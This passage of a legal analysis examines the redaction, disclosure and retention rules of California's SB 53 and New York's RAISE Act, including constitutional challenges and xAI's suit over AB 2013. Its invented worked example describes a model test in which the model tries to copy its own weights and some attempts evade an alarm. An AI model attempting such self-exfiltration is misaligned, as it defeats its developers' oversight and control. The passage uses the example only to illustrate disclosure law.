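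These disputes may seldom arise in practice, because a developer can usually summarise an assessment without describing the evaluator's method closely.

### The takings argument

SB 53's opening findings don't mention trade secrets, so they don't explain why the legislature let developers withhold them. An obvious policy reason is that companies would invest less in testing if rivals could copy the results for free. There is also a constitutional reason, because the Fifth Amendment forbids both the states and the federal government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

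In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register its pesticides, and a federal statute allowed the agency to disclose some of it. The Court reasoned that the owner of a trade secret has mainly a right to exclude others, which publication destroys. It then considered whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted the data, and reached different answers for different years:

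- Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised confidentiality for data that a company had designated as trade secrets, so later disclosure could be a taking.
- After 1978, the statute warned companies that the agency might disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, could not complain.
- Before 1972, the statute made no such promise, so the company had no firm expectation to rely on.

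A state defending compulsory disclosure would rely on the ruling about data submitted after 1978. California could have announced that developers must publish everything, and any developer that released a model afterwards would have done so knowing the terms.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows the weakness in that defence. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed officials to publish the lists if publication could benefit public health. The full federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck the law down as a taking. The lead opinion rejected the state's claim that companies had agreed to a fair exchange, because they received only permission to keep selling a lawful product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as a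 special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information about their hazards.

It therefore matters whether frontier models are more like pesticides or raisins. SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risks, which supports the comparison with pesticides. But a developer doesn't need a state licence to release a model in California, so the state gives it nothing equivalent to a pesticide registration.

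The Ninth Circuit's more recent decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) is more favorable to the states. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report on certain price increases and publishes the reports, but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA, argued that any use of that public-interest exception would be a taking. The court applied the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers a rule's economic effect, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. It found that none of these factors supported PhRMA and rejected this challenge to the law as a whole.

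Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed about the takings claim. He noted that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute protection there. This reasoning depends partly on Oregon's history, and the case didn't involve the disclosure of any particular secret. Oregon has never published information that a manufacturer claimed as a trade secret, though it had received 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020.

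PhRMA has asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision. One of the questions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 the Court invited the federal government to give its view. If heavy regulation defeats a company's expectations, the argument fits AI developers less well than drug makers, because few American rules governed frontier models before SB 53.

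California and New York could probably have required developers to publish some trade secrets, especially information they produced about serious hazards once they knew the rule. But the states would have risked years of litigation, and possibly large payments, over any secret that lost all its value when published. A blanket exception for trade secrets avoids that risk, but the Constitution probably didn't require one that broad, since Oregon's model lets officials override a claim of secrecy when the public interest demands it.

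The takings argument also does not justify hiding results just because they are bad. In a footnote to *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that disclosure could amount to the taking of a trade secret if it destroyed a company's edge over competitors, but not if the company lost customers because they learned that its product was harmful. A developer that loses sales because its report reveals that its model is dangerous has suffered the second kind of loss.

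### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment also limits what a government can force people to say. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, so a company could invoke it even against a duty to publish well-known facts.

Courts apply one of three standards to a duty like this. If a law compels a company to express opinions on a controversial subject, courts generally apply *strict scrutiny*, under which the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest and usually fails. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The most lenient standard, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), covers requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information. Courts uphold these requirements if they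 reasonably relate to a legitimate interest and are neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

The developers' best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably compelled non-commercial speech and would fail strict scrutiny, because a company had to reveal its opinions about contested kinds of content. A developer could make a parallel argument against SB 53, which requires each large developer to explain how it approaches another contested category, catastrophic risk. Even a company that considers such risks unrealistic has to publish a framework for managing them.

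Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the litigation over AB 2013, replies in an amicus brief that courts have long allowed compelled disclosures about products, such as ingredients and drug interactions. It distinguishes *X Corp.* on the ground that the law in that case made platforms restate their policies in categories prescribed by the state and so take positions on political controversies. The brief is partisan and defends a law about training data, but its reasoning applies well to SB 53's transparency reports, which mostly contain test results and facts about a particular model.

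The reasoning in *Stolfi* gives less support to the framework requirements. The court upheld Oregon's reporting duties under intermediate scrutiny because they concerned "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market. A frontier AI framework must also cover a developer's internal use of models that nobody can buy. Large developers must publish a justification whenever they materially change the framework, which resembles Oregon's requirement that manufacturers explain in narrative form why they had raised a price. The judges split on that requirement, and Judge Bea would have struck it down, although he accepted duties to report plain facts such as the price and the year's sales revenue.

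California can fairly respond that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own methods and thresholds and write that it considers a risk remote. The developer doesn't have to adopt the state's opinion of the danger. That makes SB 53 easier to defend than a law that dictates the message, though the comparison with *X Corp.* remains a real risk. *X Corp.* doesn't bind federal courts in New York, which are in a different circuit.

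The right to redact trade secrets helps the states much less here than it does against a takings claim. It may make a disclosure less burdensome, but it doesn't let a developer redact an explanation just because the developer objects to giving one.

### xAI's suit against the training-data law

These arguments are already before the courts in a challenge to another California law. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. A law firm's alert on Mondaq lists twelve items the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. AB 2013 has no redaction clause.

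xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It argued that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in words that Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from the complaint. The company made three constitutional claims:

- the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment;
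- it compels speech, contrary to the First;
- it is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose, contrary to the Fourteenth.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that xAI sought a declaration that AB 2013 is unconstitutional and a permanent injunction against enforcing it. xAI also asked for a preliminary injunction while the case proceeded. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI claimed in its motion that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies like it develop their models.

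Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that the company had not shown it was likely to win on any of the three claims, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) explains. (CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also supports California in the case.)

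The takings claim failed at that stage for lack of detail. According to PPC Land, a news site, xAI needed to show that the information AB 2013 would make it publish was a trade secret under California or federal law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that xAI had instead relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

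His ruling leaves open whether training data can be a trade secret and, if it can, whether California may publish it. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. Another legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened xAI's case by posting their own summaries without apparent difficulty. Neither company named a specific dataset.

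xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so AB 2013 remains in force. Even a ruling for California would settle only the preliminary injunction, and xAI could still try to prove its claims with better evidence.

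### What the suit means for SB 53

xAI's suit doesn't challenge SB 53. The company's own frontier AI framework is dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, in the list of authorities in the brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology.

A victory for xAI on its takings claim would have little effect on SB 53, because SB 53 lets developers redact their trade secrets instead of publishing them. A developer challenging SB 53 on the same ground would have to show that the law still exposed a particular secret, perhaps because a court had defined "trade secret" too narrowly or rejected a redaction as unnecessary. That claim would concern only the disputed redaction and would leave the rest of the law in force.

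A victory on speech could matter much more. If the Ninth Circuit held that a company's account of its training data is not commercial speech, developers could argue that an account of their approach to catastrophic risk deserves at least as much protection, and the redaction clause would not resolve that argument. California could still point to differences between the laws, particularly that the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in helping consumers compare chatbots.

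If California wins, developers could still redact trade secrets under SB 53, because that right comes from the statute and doesn't depend on the Constitution. But the state would have more freedom to narrow the exception later, for example by adding a public-interest override like Oregon's.

Judge Bernal wasn't interpreting SB 53, but his treatment of the evidence is also a warning to developers. A company defending a redaction in court would need to identify the information and explain why it was valuable, how the company had protected it and what a competitor could do with it. At the hearing in February, xAI compared its training data to ingredients. The comparison is reasonable, since the tobacco companies in *Reilly* were protecting ingredient lists, but xAI still had to prove that its own ingredients were secret.

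## What must a developer say about a redaction, and does leaving something out count as one?

A developer that redacts a document must say so in that document. The California statute, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the developer to "describe the character and justification of the redaction", and New York's clause imposes the same duty. Neither law defines "character" or "justification" or supplies a sample notice, so developers have to decide how much to write.

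### What "character" and "justification" mean

"Character" and "justification" presumably mean different things, since courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. A developer describes the character of a redaction by saying what kind of information it removed, and gives the justification by saying why. Writing only "We removed a test result" would leave out the justification, just as writing only "We removed this to protect public safety" would leave out the character.

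Guides to the laws tend to mention only half of the duty. Gluck's chart lists a duty to "publicly describe redactions" but not to justify them, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions "justification and recordkeeping requirements" but not description. A company that worked from either guide could easily publish an incomplete notice.

The character of a redaction probably includes its size as well as its subject. The statute refers to the character "of the redaction", not of the information. A reader who sees only "[redacted]" can't tell whether the developer removed one number or ten pages. A black bar over the original text shows the length, so the developer doesn't need to explain it.

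It is harder to say how much a justification requires. One of the five permitted grounds doesn't justify a redaction by itself, because the redaction must also be necessary to protect it. A full justification would therefore explain what harm could follow from publishing the particular information. Both laws also require a large developer to publish "a justification for that modification" when it changes its framework, and the word "safety" alone would hardly justify a change. A developer could still argue that naming a ground, such as "public safety", is enough for a redaction, because the sentence of the statute that requires the justification refers to "the concerns that justify redaction".

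The bill's opponents seem to have expected that justifying a redaction would take more than a one-word label. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to "requiring developers to justify redactions". They wanted the law to exempt trade secrets, cybersecurity information and other confidential material from disclosure, but the legislature kept the duty to justify redactions.

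### Where the description must appear

The description must appear "in any published version of the document". A private letter to Cal OES wouldn't satisfy this. A general policy on another web page wouldn't either, because someone who downloads the document might never see it. The developer can choose where in the document to put the description, such as in a note beside each gap or a list in an appendix.

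The word "any" suggests that every version the developer publishes must include the description. If a company publishes the same report as a web page and a PDF, both need it, and so does a later corrected edition if the material is still missing. A fuller copy that the company gives to an outside evaluator in confidence is not a published version.

System cards complicate the duty to explain redactions because they mix material the law requires with material the developer chose to add. The duty applies when a developer redacts information "pursuant to this subdivision", and a developer doesn't need the subdivision's permission to withhold something it never had to publish. If it blacks out a paragraph about how well its model writes poetry, it probably doesn't have to explain why. But readers can't tell from a black bar whether the law required the hidden text, so a careful developer would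 explain every redaction in the card.

### When a developer may say less

A developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Under this wording, if a full explanation would do harm, the developer still has to give the fullest one that wouldn't.

Suppose a developer removes a model's answer to a question about growing a dangerous virus. If naming the virus would show attackers where the model is most useful, the developer can leave out the name. It can still tell readers that the missing text is an answer about growing a virus, because that wouldn't help attackers.

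A developer can limit its explanation of a redaction only because of the concerns that justify the redaction itself. If it redacts a trade secret, for example, it can keep the explanation short to stop competitors from working out the secret, but not to avoid upsetting customers or investors.

How much a developer can explain depends on the grounds for the redaction. A competitor usually gains little from learning that a company has an in-house test method it won't share, so a developer can describe most trade secret redactions quite fully. National security redactions can require vaguer descriptions. If a developer wrote that it had removed "a correct answer about the design of a nuclear weapon", it would reveal what the model can do, so it might have to write only that it had removed part of an assessment to protect national security.

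In an extreme case, admitting that anything is missing could be harmful, for example if a company is forbidden to reveal that a classified test took place. The qualifier seems to permit complete silence in that case, so readers couldn't tell the redacted report from a complete one. Such cases should be very rare, because a bland notice ("we have removed a passage to comply with federal law") will almost always be safe, and the developer must include one if it is. The qualifier doesn't affect the separate duty to keep the removed information.

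### Whether one notice can cover many redactions

Both statutes refer to a redaction in the singular, which suggests that a developer must describe each one separately. This isn't conclusive, because both states' general rules for reading statutes let the singular include the plural. The singular wording matters less than whether a reader can match each gap with its explanation.

One notice is enough for several redactions that have the same character and justification. A developer that removes forty answers from a biology test for one reason can explain the removals in a sentence. But if the report's title page says, "We have redacted parts of this report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety," a reader who reaches a gap on page 30 doesn't know which of these applies or what kind of information is missing. The statute requires the developer to give the actual justification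 for a redaction, and this notice only lists possible ones.

The developer could solve this with little effort by marking each gap with a letter and explaining each letter once in a key. For example, A could stand for biology answers that could help an attacker, and B for details of the developer's alarms.

When someone sues a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act for withheld records, the agency normally files an itemised list called a *Vaughn* index, after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). The index matches each withheld passage with a legal exemption and explains why the exemption applies. In *Judicial Watch v. FDA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that agencies can use sufficiently specific codes and categories instead of repeating the same explanation. That seems a sensible standard for AI developers too, although neither state adopted it. There is reason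 to expect at least as much from a developer's notice, because its readers may never get anything more, whereas a judge can ask to see the records an agency withheld.

### A worked example

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, is about to publish a transparency report on its imaginary model, Heron. The draft contains this passage:

> We tested whether Heron could copy its own weights out of a replica of the system that stores them. An alarm stopped 47 of its 50 attempts. The other three began at the contractor login page.

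Larkfield hasn't finished fixing the login page, so it removes the last sentence. It could put any of these notices in the gap:

- **The ground alone:** "Redacted: cybersecurity."
- **The ground and the type of information:** "Redacted to protect our cybersecurity: one sentence on where the other three attempts began."
- **The ground, the type and the expected harm:** "Redacted to protect our cybersecurity: one sentence on where the other three attempts began. An intruder could use it to avoid our alarm."

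The notice that gives only the ground doesn't meet the duty. Even if the word "cybersecurity" counts as a justification, it doesn't describe the character of the redaction, because readers can't tell from it whether the missing text is about the cause of the failures, the damage they could have done or Larkfield's plans for fixing them.

Adding the type of information fixes that defect, but Larkfield may still not have justified the redaction, because it hasn't explained what harm it expects. A court might well accept the notice here, since it's clear why a company would hide a way past its alarm. It should be less willing to accept the same formula where the connection is harder to see. If a notice reads "Redacted to protect trade secrets: a test score", for example, readers can't tell what a competitor could do with the score.

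The notice that adds the expected harm clearly meets both parts of the duty and is only one sentence longer. Writing that sentence also makes Larkfield check its own reasoning, because a company that can't finish "an intruder could use it to..." probably doesn't have a good reason for the redaction.

Larkfield couldn't use the qualifier to justify a shorter notice. The report already discloses that three attempts got past the alarm, so even the fullest notice gives an intruder almost nothing new. Larkfield doesn't have to add that the login page is still unfixed, since an intruder would then know that the route was still open. If Larkfield also had good reason to redact the number of successful attempts, it could leave "the other three" out of the notice and refer to "details of a security test".

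Larkfield could also have kept the words "The other three all began at" and removed only the name of the page. Readers could then have told from the sentence what kind of fact was missing. This would also fit better with the rule that a redaction has to be necessary.

### Leaving something out instead

Larkfield could have avoided all of this by writing a vaguer report:

> We tested whether Heron could copy its own weights out of a replica of the system that stores them. An alarm stopped most of its attempts.

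This passage has no gap, so Larkfield has nothing to explain. Readers don't learn that the failures had a common cause, or even how many there were, and they have no sign that Larkfield knows more.

The law treats the two versions differently because of the wording of its redaction clause. The clause applies when a developer "redacts information in a document", and it requires the developer to keep "the unredacted information". Both phrases imply that the information was in the document and the developer took it out, so a developer that never included the information has omitted it rather than redacted it.

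| | Redaction | Omission of something the law doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need one of the five grounds? | Yes | No |
| Does it have to be necessary? | Yes | No |
| Must the developer tell readers? | Yes, as far as the ground permits | No |
| Must the developer keep the information for five years? | Yes | Not under this clause |
| Can it make the document misleading? | Yes | Yes |

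A developer can therefore leave out a fact merely because it is embarrassing, though it couldn't redact the same fact for that reason.

A developer can leave a lot out of its transparency reports, because the laws require only "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results, and a summary leaves out most of what it summarises. In California, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports. New York's law does not include that encouragement.

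### What a general document must still contain

A developer can't leave out a whole item that the law lists. "We assessed the model and decided to release it" doesn't summarise an assessment's results, because it doesn't give them. A large developer must also summarise the results of every assessment it carried out under its framework. If it ran six and summarised only the five with reassuring results, its report wouldn't comply, however detailed those summaries were.

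The duty to summarise assessments covers only those "conducted pursuant to" the framework, so a developer may be able to leave out an engineer's informal experiment. Gluck points out that neither law expressly requires any particular test. A developer that never looks for a danger has no result to summarise, although it must still describe its approach to assessment in its framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk gives developers more discretion, because a risk has to be "foreseeable and material". In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says these words give companies the "ability to eliminate risks" that they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. A developer that rules out a risk on these grounds before testing may never have to mention it in a transparency report. If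 it assesses the risk under its framework and then finds it immaterial, it should still have to summarise that finding.

From January 2027, New York will require more of frameworks than California does, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds the words "in detail" to California's requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* is wrong on this point when it tells clients that New York uses "the same language" as California.

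The difference affects redaction as well as length. A California framework might state that the company "restricts access to model weights and monitors for intrusions", which is just enough to describe an approach. In New York, the developer would probably have to explain how it restricts access and what sort of monitoring it does. If some of those details were too sensitive to publish, the developer would need to redact them and explain the redaction. Readers in California should benefit too if the developer posts one framework for both states.

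Developers can still argue about how much detail New York requires. Cooley notes that the first version of the RAISE Act required a developer's safety protocol to "detail testing procedures". The final version doesn't single out testing in this way, so a developer might claim that it no longer has to describe each test closely. But a court would be reluctant to treat the added words "in detail" as meaningless.

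The words "in detail" apply only to frameworks. Transparency reports will need only summaries in New York, as in California. The DFS office may be able to change that, because the RAISE Act lets it "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. If the office required developers to publish the score on every test, for instance, a developer that wanted to hide a score would have to redact it openly.

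### False and misleading statements

Both laws forbid a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Kilpatrick Townsend discusses this ban and the redaction clause under a single heading, which makes sense because the ban is the main limit on what a developer can achieve by leaving things out.

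The ban covers statements, so it doesn't apply to a developer that writes nothing about a subject. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), which concerned one part of a federal rule against misleading investors. The Court held that a company doesn't violate that part by staying completely silent, even about something it had a duty to disclose, but can violate it with a half-truth, a statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact. The decision doesn't control how courts read state AI laws, but the word "misleading" naturally covers half-truths.

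Larkfield's vaguer passage is probably lawful on this test. "An alarm stopped most of its attempts" is true, and it makes clear that some attempts succeeded. Larkfield would have had a serious problem if it had written "our alarm reliably stops Heron from copying its weights", because the alarm failed in 6% of attempts and one success could be enough to lose the weights.

The structure of a document can also make an omission misleading. If a company writes "we carried out the following assessments" and lists five, readers will assume there were only five. Leaving out a worrying sixth would mislead them, even if everything on the list was true.

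Redactions can mislead in the same way. If Larkfield kept "an alarm stopped 47 attempts" but blacked out the total, readers might suppose that the alarm had stopped every attempt. A clear notice makes this mistake less likely because readers know that something is missing. Developers therefore have a legal reason to redact openly rather than omit silently when the missing fact would change how readers understand the rest.

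The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. If Larkfield's engineers left out one alarming result because they had checked the equipment and concluded it was faulty, the exception would probably protect the company even if they were wrong. It wouldn't protect the company if its managers knew the result was sound and cut it to make the model look safer.

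The false-statement rule may not cover a developer that lies about why it redacted something. Suppose it removes an embarrassing result and cites public safety as the reason. This may not be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the rule for large developers covers only statements about following their own frameworks, not the statute. But the developer would still have broken the description duty, because it hasn't given the redaction's real justification. The redaction itself would also be unlawful if no permitted ground made it necessary.

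### Whether a deliberately thin document is a redacted one

Suppose a company has a candid 80-page internal assessment but publishes a bland 3-page summary to avoid having to explain any redactions. The summary has no gaps and no false statements. Has the company redacted the other 77 pages?

There is a reasonable argument that leaving something out counts as a redaction. To "redact" can mean to edit a text for publication, not only to black out parts of it, and readers are worse off when a developer deletes a passage without trace than when it leaves a visible gap. SB 53's rule of liberal construction also supports this reading, because the Assembly committee said that one of the act's purposes was to prevent "obfuscation" of the kind the tobacco industry practised when it hid what it knew about cancer. The committee also worried that differences in the detail of model cards could make some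 models look safer than others. If developers can avoid the duty to explain by writing less, the most secretive companies will have to explain the least.

The argument is strongest for frameworks. The laws define a framework as a developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a large developer must follow its framework and publish it. On a natural reading, the company has to publish the same framework that its staff follow, so giving staff a long version and the public a short one removes information from the framework. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described the duty in the committee's analysis as one to publish the framework "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", so he seems to have had in mind a full document with parts missing. One legislator's description doesn't carry much weight, however, and a developer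 could reply that its detailed staff manuals support the framework but aren't part of it.

The word "summaries" is a problem for the argument that omissions from transparency reports are redactions. If every omission from a summary were a redaction, the developer would need to show that one of the five grounds made it necessary. Keeping the summary short isn't one of those grounds, so almost every summary would be unlawful, which the legislature can't have meant.

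The bill's history also supports the developers here. In July 2025, the bill required "the results of any risk assessment" in transparency reports and a safety protocol written "in specific detail", according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature replaced the results with summaries and removed "in specific detail". The trade groups thanked it for these changes in the same letter where they complained about having to justify redactions. It would be odd for a court to put the detail back by treating its absence as a redaction.

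A court would therefore probably reject the claim that a thin transparency report is redacted merely because the developer knew more than it published. It might decide differently if the developer had finished the report it meant to publish, then deleted a paragraph and left no sign of the deletion, because the developer would then have removed information from the document, which is what the clause describes. The developer's lawyers could prevent the problem by advising staff to leave sensitive facts out of the first draft.

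A state attorney general could usually avoid arguing over whether an omission counts as a redaction by checking whether the document contains what the law requires. A developer needs the redaction clause only to withhold something it would otherwise have to publish. It can leave out the details of an assessment without using the clause, as long as its summary conveys the results. If the summary is too thin to do that, the document doesn't comply, and the clause excuses the gap only if the developer had a permitted ground for the redaction and described it.

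## Who keeps the unredacted version, and who can see it or contest a redaction?

Both laws require a developer that redacts a document to "retain the unredacted information for five years", and neither requires it to give anyone a copy. Officials who want to read the removed text have to use powers from other laws. Readers who doubt a redaction can complain to an attorney general, but they can't make the developer show them anything.

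### What the developer must keep

The phrase "unredacted information" must mean the information as it stood before the redaction. It could literally mean whatever the developer didn't redact, but the developer has already published that part, so a duty to keep it would be pointless.

Both clauses refer to information, not a document, so a developer could argue that keeping only the removed passages is enough. But someone checking a redaction needs the surrounding text to judge whether a smaller one would have been sufficient. Keeping an unredacted copy of every published version is safer and costs almost nothing.

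The duty covers the unredacted text but not the evidence behind it. Larkfield, the imaginary company from the previous section, removed a sentence revealing that three attempts to copy a model's weights began at its contractor login page. It must keep that sentence, but the clause doesn't require it to keep the test logs or the emails in which staff discussed the redaction.

Larkfield doesn't have to write down its full reasons either. This leaves a gap when a developer shortens its public explanation because a fuller one would do harm, since the fuller one may not exist anywhere. National Law Review advises companies to keep a file of their evaluations, approvals and support for public statements, which is sensible but more than the redaction clause requires.

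### When the five years begin

Neither law gives a start date. The period could run from the day the developer first publishes a document with the redaction, the day it most recently publishes one that repeats the redaction, or the day it removes the last redacted version from its website.

Suppose Larkfield revises its frontier AI framework twice:

- On 1 March 2026, it publishes the framework and redacts a paragraph about its alarm settings.
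- On 10 February 2027, it publishes a revised framework that still redacts the alarm paragraph and also redacts a new paragraph about how it monitors its models.
- On 20 January 2028, it publishes another revision. It has retired the alarm, so it drops that paragraph entirely, and it prints the monitoring paragraph in full. It takes down the 2027 version on the same day.

| Start of the five years | Larkfield may discard the alarm paragraph after | Larkfield may discard the monitoring paragraph after |
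|---|---|---|
| First publication with the redaction | 1 March 2031 | 10 February 2032 |
| Latest publication with the redaction | 10 February 2032 | 10 February 2032 |
| Removal of the last redacted version | 20 January 2033 | 20 January 2033 |

The wording best supports counting the five years from the latest publication. The duty applies when a developer "redacts information in a document", and each version of the framework is a separate document, so publishing a redacted revision starts a new five-year period. Reviewing the framework without publishing a new version would not restart the period.

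This reading has an odd result for documents that never change. If a transparency report for an old model stayed online for six years, the developer could destroy the redacted text after five. Counting from the day the document comes down would avoid that, but it's hard to read the clause that way. A cautious developer would use the latest date anyway.

New York's law applies only from 1 January 2027. If Larkfield's first framework is still online that day, Larkfield will arguably be publishing it to comply with New York's law too. New York's five-year retention period for the alarm paragraph could then start on 1 January, ten months after California's. The February revision would soon make the difference irrelevant.

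Even after the five years end, deliberately destroying the text is a crime under California's Penal Code if you know it is about to be produced in a lawful investigation.

### What the attorneys general can demand

The redaction clauses in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act don't let regulators see the removed text on request, so officials would need some other legal authority to get it. The first version of the RAISE Act gave New York's attorney general and homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

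Section 11180 of California's Government Code lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, and section 11181 lets that person subpoena documents. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice and enforces SB 53, so these powers should cover an investigation into a suspicious redaction.

If a company refuses to comply with the subpoena, the attorney general would have to ask a court to enforce it. Under *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court's main decision on the subject, the court would check that the law authorises the inquiry, that the demand is specific enough and that the documents are reasonably relevant. The attorney general doesn't need proof of a violation first. The decision compares this power to a grand jury's, which can investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

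A subpoena for the full text of one published report would easily be specific and relevant. The developer could object that the text contains trade secrets, but investigators can read it without making it public. Section 11183 makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed documents, except in limited circumstances such as testimony in court.

New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers businesses that engage in "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality. The attorney general can issue subpoenas in connection with a case under that section. A single bad redaction could arguably count as repeated, because the statute defines repeated conduct to include conduct that affects more than one person, and a report on a public website has many readers.

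Either attorney general could also sue first and demand the unredacted text through pretrial discovery. Suing without having seen the passage would be risky, so a subpoena is the more likely first step.

A state subpoena might not be enough to obtain a passage that the developer redacted because it is classified. Federal law controls who may see classified information, and a company couldn't show it to a state lawyer without federal permission.

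An attorney general also needs a reason to look at a particular redaction, and the confidential filings could provide one. A redaction looks suspicious if the company's quarterly internal-use summary describes a serious danger and its public report redacts the same subject with only a vague notice. In New York, the DFS office will be able to share these summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The matching provision in California's statute, as AGORA reproduces it, covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't list the summaries. Cal OES may therefore lack clear authority to share them, even though they may be the most useful evidence it has.

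### What the DFS office can demand

Cal OES receives filings to review, but SB 53 does not give it the power to demand the unredacted text of a published document. New York's DFS office has more options, mainly because it can make rules.

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, lists "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" among the additional requirements the office may consider. The office could use this power to require a complete copy of every framework a developer redacts. That wouldn't conflict with the redaction clause, because the clause covers documents a developer publishes, and sending a copy to the state isn't publication.

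Developers might challenge such a rule by arguing that permission to "consider" a requirement isn't permission to impose one. This argument seems weak, since the act's preceding sentence authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act, and a power only to consider rules would have little use. Developers could also cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down an indoor smoking code because a state health council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. However, the RAISE Act specifically mentions the transmission of frameworks, so a rule about it should be fairly safe. A rule demanding unredacted transparency reports would rest on the act's more general wording.

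The office would also have to protect what it collected. The RAISE Act's exemption from New York's public records law doesn't mention frameworks that developers send to the office under a future rule. The public records law has its own exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger someone's life or safety. Those exemptions would cover much of the redacted text, though the office might have to justify them for each passage.

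The office could perhaps also ask each company to list its redactions through the registration system. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Developers would reply that the act already lists what the statement must identify (the company's names, offices, owners and contacts) and that redactions are nothing like those items. The contacts must receive the office's inquiries about the act, so the office can at least ask a company about a redaction, but the act doesn't expressly require the company to answer.

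It's less clear whether the office could subpoena the text. The head of the DFS has subpoena powers under New York's Financial Services Law, but the legislature wrote them with banks, insurers and other financial businesses in mind. The RAISE Act is in the General Business Law and has no subpoena clause. A developer could reasonably argue that the DFS powers don't apply, and the office could avoid that dispute by asking the attorney general to investigate.

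### What officials have done so far

New York has spent the last months of 2026 preparing to enforce its law. Attorney General Letitia James warned at a press conference on 21 September that companies could face civil penalties, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review reports that she announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, that the state has opened its registration portal, and that DFS guidance makes internal-use summaries due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. It mentions no guidance on redactions but advises companies to record their redaction decisions.

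New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the centre will work with the DFS office to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. If companies submit only the published versions, the reviewers will not see the redacted text.

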